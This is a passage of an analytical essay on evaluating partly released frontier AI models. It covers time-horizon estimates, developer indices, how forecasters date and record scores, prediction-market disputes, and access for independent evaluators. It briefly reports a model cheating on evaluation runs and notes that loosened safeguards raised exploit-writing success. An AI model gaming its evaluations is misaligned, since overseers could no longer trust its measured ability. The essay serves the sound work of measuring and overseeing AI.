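In May, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

| Estimate for Mythos Preview | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, combined scores | 16 hours | 2.7 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified conversion | 34 hours | 11 hours |
| Line fitted to Anthropic's index | 40 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Extrapolation from the speed of progress | 87 hours | None |
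| METR's own test | At least 16 hours | About 3.1 hours |

Donahue's estimate seems exactly right, but METR's tasks stop giving reliable results at roughly the 16 hours it reported, so a model with a true horizon of 40 hours might have got much the same result. METR's interval contains every estimate except 87 hours, and because its longest task takes 30 hours, METR could hardly rule out even that estimate.

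The 80% horizons are a fairer comparison because METR has many tasks that take a few hours. Blockchain News gives METR's result as three hours and six minutes. Donahue's estimate was 13% too low, the estimate from the line fitted to Anthropic's index was 77% too high, and the SWE-bench conversion was about three and a half times too high. This suggests that combining many tests works better than relying on one that is nearly saturated. But this is only one model, and a curved version of Donahue's fit gave 1.4 hours. METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while the published scores probably come from a stronger one.

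METR's figures are also uncertain because nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, METR's 16-hour horizon could really be 7 or 37 hours. The doubling time of the horizons hardly changed in that analysis, so METR's results are better evidence of the trend than of any one model's horizon.

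METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If METR ran the April version of Mythos Preview on these tasks, it could better test April's estimates. But tasks that take people longer may not get steadily harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's existing tasks barely increase in difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, then become much harder. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours follow the earlier pattern.

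All four estimates also relied on figures Anthropic had published about its own model. If those figures were too favourable, every estimate would be too high, so their agreement would not independently confirm them. Donahue cites earlier research in which developers' reported scores were about 1.1 percentage points too high on average. An error of that size near the top of SWE-bench Verified would change the horizon by roughly 16% in the simple formula above.

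METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses, and the internal figures also come from developers. Even so, gaps this large suggest that such estimates are far too high for ordinary work.

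### What Anthropic's own index adds and hides

Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview describes an index that lets outsiders compare a model they can't use with its predecessors. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Most of the tests are internal, which makes them less likely than public ones to leak into a model's training data. To show how uncertain the scores were, Anthropic recalculated them 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests.

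Outsiders can't see most of the tests in Anthropic's index or rerun its calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that a different reasonable selection of tests could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker, and that few existing tests are hard enough to measure it well. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models do better on software tests, and worse on maths tests, than their overall scores suggest. An index with many software tests would therefore favour them, and outsiders don't know what share of Anthropic's index is software tests.

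*How good is Mythos?* used Epoch AI's code and the published results to estimate Mythos Preview's score on the public index at 160 to 161.5, one to two months ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's index, the model was five to seven months ahead. But Anthropic's score converts to about 161 on the public scale, so the two indices give the model roughly the same score.

Anthropic's trend includes only its own earlier models, while the public one also includes its competitors'. Anthropic's index scores Opus 4.6 lower, at about 152.5 compared with 155.2 on the public index, which makes the step to the next model look bigger. Anthropic's graph is therefore better evidence of a speedup at Anthropic than of one across the whole field.

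The index can't show why progress sped up. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributes the gain to human research rather than help from AI, but it concedes that this is the evidence it can least support publicly.

Outsiders can still test some interpretations of the scores. In November METR published a graph of the index that included unnamed internal models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew it with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data well. Nobody could have tried this if Anthropic had published only one figure for the acceleration.

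### Proofs and software flaws

Some evidence doesn't depend on the developer's scores. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released mathematical proofs by an internal model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major conjecture in topology. The main result is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. Mathematicians can verify it without access to the model or trust in OpenAI by running the checker themselves, then reading the definitions and the final statement to confirm that they mean what OpenAI says. The model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had found it before.

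Outsiders can also check the published flaws from Project Glasswing without using the model, but neither a correct proof nor a real flaw shows how often the model succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts, while a model that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts on average. Both can produce the same proof, but the first needs about fifty times as many attempts on average. Anthropic's report says that Opus 4.6 wrote working attacks on Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Someone who had seen only those two attacks could have confirmed that they worked and still greatly overrated the model.

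If a model solves a problem on its first attempt, that may be good evidence that it would solve the same problem again. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, according to Nguyen and Fithian. But a developer can try hundreds of problems and publish only the solutions it gets, and those solutions are weak evidence of whether the model will solve the next problem.

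It's also hard to tell from a finished result how much people helped. A published proof could look the same whether an expert suggested the main idea or the model found it alone. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

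Developers could make such results much more informative by naming the problems beforehand and reporting the failures. If a company listed 20 problems and its model solved 6, outsiders could estimate a success rate of 30% for problems of that kind, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 54%. They would still need to know the computing budget and what people had contributed.

Even then, the evidence would come from subjects where answers are easy to check. AI has improved most in these subjects because developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A model that can settle a famous conjecture may still be poor at deciding which research is worth doing.

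### What each kind of evidence can support

The table ranks the evidence by how securely it supports the claim beside it.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checked proofs and confirmed flaws | The model did this at least once, perhaps with help | Success rate, cost and human contribution |
| 2 | An outside evaluator's published results | How often one version succeeds on particular tasks | Longer tasks, other settings and later versions |
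| 3 | The developer's scores on several unsaturated public tests | A rough comparison with other models | Favourable settings and memorised answers |
| 4 | The developer's private index | Whether its own models are improving faster | Which tests it uses, and why progress changed |
| 5 | A time horizon estimated from many scores | A wide range of plausible horizons | Where in that range the model falls |
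| 6 | A time horizon estimated from one nearly saturated test | The model is probably better than its predecessor | How much better |

A lower-ranked source can still answer a question that a higher-ranked one can't. One working example is enough to show a government that an attack is possible. To estimate how many attacks a criminal could carry out for $10,000, the government needs a success rate and a cost, and may have to get both from the developer. Working examples that outsiders have checked make it less likely that the developer invented the ability, but they can't show that the reported success rate is right.

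## How should forecasters record a partly released model?

A forecaster recording a restricted model's score also has to choose a date for it. A model released to everyone at once has one obvious date, but Claude Mythos Preview has several. METR tested it in March 2026, Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and METR published the model's time horizon on 8 May. Anthropic never made that model generally available, so the nearest substitute for a general release date is 9 June, when it began selling Claude Fable 5.

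### How the date changes the trend

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's data give Mythos Preview about 17.4 hours. The number of doublings between them is:

log₂(17.4 / 12) ≈ 0.54

Dividing the days between the two models by this number (0.536 before rounding) gives the time per doubling.

| Date used for Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6 | Days per doubling |
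|---|---|---|
| 15 March, METR's test | 38 | 71 |
| 7 April, announcement | 61 | 114 |
| 8 May, METR's publication | 92 | 172 |
| 9 June, public launch of Fable 5 | 124 | 231 |

The first row dates METR's test to the 15th because only the month is known. Epoch AI follows the same convention in its database of AI models. The choice of day doesn't matter over a decade of models, but here the doubling time could be anywhere from about 45 to 101 days, depending on the actual day of the test.

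The 172-day doubling time also mixes two kinds of date, because it is measured from Opus 4.6's release to METR's later publication. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, and counting from that date instead gives an interval of 77 days and a doubling time of 144 days.

None of these figures is a good estimate of how fast AI is improving, because METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. If a forecaster enters 16 hours instead of 17.4, the doubling time based on the announcement date rises from 114 to 147 days. The figures are useful only for showing how much the choice of date affects the result. Moving one date by a month made progress look a third slower. A longer series is less sensitive to the choice of date. If it starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 4.9 hours, the same change of date lengthens the doubling time from about 73 to about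 90 days.

The right date depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how fast developers can build stronger models should use the earliest date on which the tested version is known to have existed. For METR's result, which came from an early checkpoint, that is March. Someone who wants to know when customers could use an ability should use the date of general availability. Publication dates show what the public knew, but they also depend partly on the evaluator's workload. METR published its Opus 4.6 figure 15 days after the model's release and its Mythos Preview figure 31 days after the announcement. Forecasters should use the same kind of date for every model in the series.

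Access can also stop and resume. Anthropic lists the launch of Mythos 5, its suspension and its return to some US organisations as separate announcements. A record that gives only Fable 5's launch date would omit the period from 12 June to 1 July, when nobody outside the company could test it. Recording start and end dates for each period of access would show this gap.

### What trackers include

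Most forecasters copy their data from a public tracker, and so take on its decisions about which models to include.

| Tracker | What a model needs | How it treats restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | To be public, with an estimate METR can stand behind | Listed Mythos Preview anyway, marked "early" |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | At least four benchmark results | States no requirement of public access |
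| ARC Prize's verified leaderboard | To be public and from a trusted provider | May test before release, then publishes within 30 days of it |
| Arena | To be generally available | May list a score up to two weeks before public access, marked "preliminary" |

METR says it applies the same policy in all cases, but Mythos Preview was not open to the public on 8 May. METR either made an exception or treated the announcement as enough. It also warns that its list is incomplete. It prioritizes tests that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. A model's absence from the chart is therefore not evidence that it is weak.

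The Epoch Capabilities Index can include a restricted model as soon as enough scores exist, but those scores are more likely to be flattering. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, so it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. Those independent scores are the most likely to be missing when outsiders can't use a model.

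Epoch AI's separate database of models has one field for a model's "publication, announcement, or release date", so the dates may mark different events. Another field records access and uses "Unreleased" for models that the public cannot use, so a model used by 200 organisations gets the same label as one that nobody outside its developer has used.

ARC Prize does not let sponsors impose embargoes. When it tests a model before release, it promises to publish the results no later than 30 days after the public release. If the model is never released publicly, the deadline never takes effect, so a bad result for a model like Mythos Preview could stay private indefinitely without breaking the policy.

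Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* has the most detailed rules for early scores. The developer must promise publicly to open the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested version is the same one it will release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public one. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, but a developer can still withdraw an anonymous, unreleased model partway through testing.

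These rules change when an ability first appears on a graph. A tracker that includes only public models would show Mythos-level ability arriving on 9 June, while one that includes restricted models would show it on 7 April, nine weeks earlier. Comparing two trackers doesn't always reveal a missing model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it also lacks any model that METR left out.

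### Questions that turn on the word "released"

The same ambiguity costs money when people bet on AI releases. In spring 2026, the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi each had a question about when Anthropic would release Mythos to the public. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was making its first "Mythos-tier" model available to the general public.

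Polymarket's question accepted any public model that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class", including one released through an open beta or an open rolling waitlist, but not a closed beta. The question resolved Yes, according to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?*, an archive of Polymarket data. Kalshi's question required a public model *called* Mythos. Its contract for a release before 15 June settled No because Mythos 5 was not public and the model that was public was called Fable 5.

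Many traders had not expected this. The price of Kalshi's contract for a release before 1 August fell from 92% to 10% on the day of the launch, according to Octagon's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* Some traders complained that the distinction was only about words and that Kalshi was enforcing its rules arbitrarily. The rule was clear enough in advance, but whether a release counted depended as much on Anthropic's branding as on its technology.

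The same thing happened on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. By then Kalshi had a second question that accepted either name, and it settled Yes that afternoon while the older one stayed open. Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, roughly estimated the chance of a Yes on the older question at about 21%, if there is an 85% chance that Anthropic ships another model of this class by the end of the year and one launch in four puts the Mythos name on the public version. The market price was a very poor forecast of AI ability.

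Other question writers had to add definitions after the event. On 9 April, two days after the launch made the word "released" ambiguous, one writer on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, explained that it meant released to the public, not limited access like Project Glasswing. A Polymarket question asked whether Anthropic would give the US government access to Mythos by 31 May. About a month before the deadline, Orrery showed both a price of 99% and a formal dispute over the settlement.

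Later questions were more precise. One was whether Anthropic would restore Mythos 5 after the June shutdown. According to Orrery, a single partner regaining access was enough for the question to resolve Yes, even if Anthropic limited access by nationality. FutureSearch asks whether a Mythos-class model will be on general sale, and not under a government-ordered suspension, on 21 May 2027. A launch for US customers alone would count.

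Some questions depend on access without mentioning it, because they resolve on a tracker's figures. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves on the highest score that Epoch AI reports, so a model that nobody can buy could decide it. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* divides answers into bands, mostly half a month wide. The 114 and 172 days in the example above fall four bands apart. The reported doubling time will move much less, because it comes from a line fitted to many models, but a shift of half a month could still change the winning band.

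A restricted model can also cross a threshold only narrowly. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* asks whether METR will estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026, and its summary of the rules doesn't require the model to be public. Blockchain News reports a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview. Changes in METR's method could easily shift the estimate by more than six minutes. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and found it hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

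It is usually better to forecast ability and access separately. Forecasters could write one question about whether any model will reach a given score on a named evaluator's test, regardless of who can use it, and another about when ordinary customers can buy a model that good. A good example of the second kind is a Manifold question about when a public model will match Mythos Preview on at least three of five named tests. It defines "public" as usable in at least the United States without a waitlist, excludes scores that developers report themselves, and resolves to the model's release date even if the scores appear later. The drawback is that somebody has to submit the model to the official leaderboards.

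### What to write beside each score

A date and a model name are not enough to identify what somebody tested. Each detail in this table has changed either a published score or what a tester was free to say.

| Detail | What to write down | How much it has mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Which saved version, and whether customers ever had it | Two versions of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts |
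| Safeguards | On, loosened or off, and the share of tasks redirected | Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of Firefox trials; a customer using Fable 5 would probably have measured about 9% |
| Effort | The setting, token limit and number of attempts | GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort and 62.7% at maximum |
| Harness | Its name and version | At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% in the other harness |
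| Tester | Who ran the test and who supplied the computing | o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's test and 10% in Epoch AI's |
| Contract terms | Whether the developer could edit, delay or block the result | OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol |

Forecasters should mark unknown details as unknown, because readers tend to assume that a blank means the ordinary setting. Similarly, when ARC Prize can't complete a test at one effort level, it states that it left that level out and why.

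It also helps forecasters to record the date they copied a score. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, so a figure copied in February may not match the chart today. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index when new results come in, which can shift a model's score slightly even if nobody has tested that model again.

This is a modest amount of work for a tracker that follows a few dozen leading models. Epoch AI already lists the two versions of Mythos Preview as separate entries in its hacking index. Doing the same for every score would take longer, and developers don't always publish the details. But a forecaster can begin with the models that set records, since those influence a trend most.

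### Places for independent evaluators

Careful records can't replace tests that nobody ran, so the most direct remedy is for developers to reserve places for independent evaluators in every early tier, including the first. The AEF-1 standard already sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the system. Charnock and colleagues argue that better access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there.

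Security is the most serious objection. An evaluator with a version that never refuses requests could use it for an attack or leak a way around the safeguards. An evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry technical know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks with accounts that expire automatically, access logs, and rooms where auditors read documents on site.

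About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview by June. If each was equally likely to leak, adding five evaluators would have raised the total risk by about 2.5%. The true figure could be higher, because an evaluator with unusually deep access is riskier than an ordinary partner. Even so, it is hard to argue that a launch with 200 participants could not have included five more.

Security measures can also conflict with an evaluator's need to keep its test questions secret. ARC Prize requires providers to keep no data from its private puzzles, because a model later trained on that data would get a score that overstates its ability. A developer that stores every request to a dangerous model to catch misuse may be unable to agree to this. The two sides would need a compromise, such as storing the requests where the people who train models can't read them.

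This remedy takes staff time from both developers and evaluators. To reduce the work for developers, Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison for each evaluation and standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate from scratch. That doesn't help evaluators, who are already too few to test every important model. A reserved place is of little use to METR if it has nobody free to do the testing, so the remedy needs funding for evaluators as well as goodwill from developers.

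Companies also worry about delay. The 20 business days in the EU's code of practice are four weeks, but the restricted phase of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days. Evaluators can work while the first customers use the model, so a staged release can provide some of this time without causing delay. The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5 would have been more than enough. For a preview as short as GPT-5.6's, the developer would have to give evaluators access about two weeks before the first customers or accept a less thorough test.

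Evaluators still wouldn't show how well the model works for ordinary users, but a developer could learn that by filling some places at random. For example, Anthropic could have chosen 100 of the 150 organisations it added in June by need and drawn the other 50 by lot from all qualified applicants. If each of the 50 had reported one randomly chosen task, the margin of error on their success rate would have been at most about 14 percentage points. That is crude, but forecasters can't calculate a margin of error from the results of hand-picked partners. However, 50 organisations with a greater need would have had to wait, which may be unacceptable when the aim is to protect hospitals and power grids.

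### Repeat tests and publication rights

An early score is more useful if someone reruns the test at general availability with the same harness, effort and tasks. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the old version after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the original test.

Evaluators have little reason to spend weeks retesting a model when they could be testing a newer one. They could repeat only a random part of the test, then run the rest if the two scores are far apart. Developers have to keep an old version running for this, but serving a few evaluators takes far less computing capacity than serving the public. For models that never reach general availability, evaluators and developers could agree on a fixed date for the second test, such as 60 days after the first customers get access. ARC Prize could close the gap in its 30-day rule in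 the same way.

Evaluators and developers should also agree on publication rights before testing starts, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing. A reasonable agreement would let the developer remove confidential details but not conclusions, and let the evaluator say that something was removed and whether it matters. METR had roughly these terms for its November report on Anthropic's research. An evaluator could also announce at the start which test it is running and when it will publish, so the public would notice if no result appeared.

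While access is voluntary, developers might respond to stricter terms by inviting fewer evaluators, which would leave the public with less evidence than it has now. A test under imperfect terms is usually better than none, provided that the evaluator publishes the terms. A developer's right to block the whole report is harder to accept, because the public would have no record of the test.

The remaining remedy is to record a range where the evidence doesn't support a single figure, which forecasters can do without anyone's permission. Mythos Preview's entry would be "at least 16 hours", with METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours beside it. GPT-5.6 Sol's entry would list all three estimates, each with its rule for counting runs in which the model cheated. Trends calculated from ranges are also ranges. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours is right and Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, the doubling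 time, using the announcement date, was at most 147 days.

Ranges can be too wide to settle a bet or fit a trend line, especially when they come from the bounds for missing data. A forecaster who needs one number can still choose one, as long as they also record the range and the assumption behind the choice. When METR or AISI later tests the model again, other people can see whether the measurement or the assumption was wrong.
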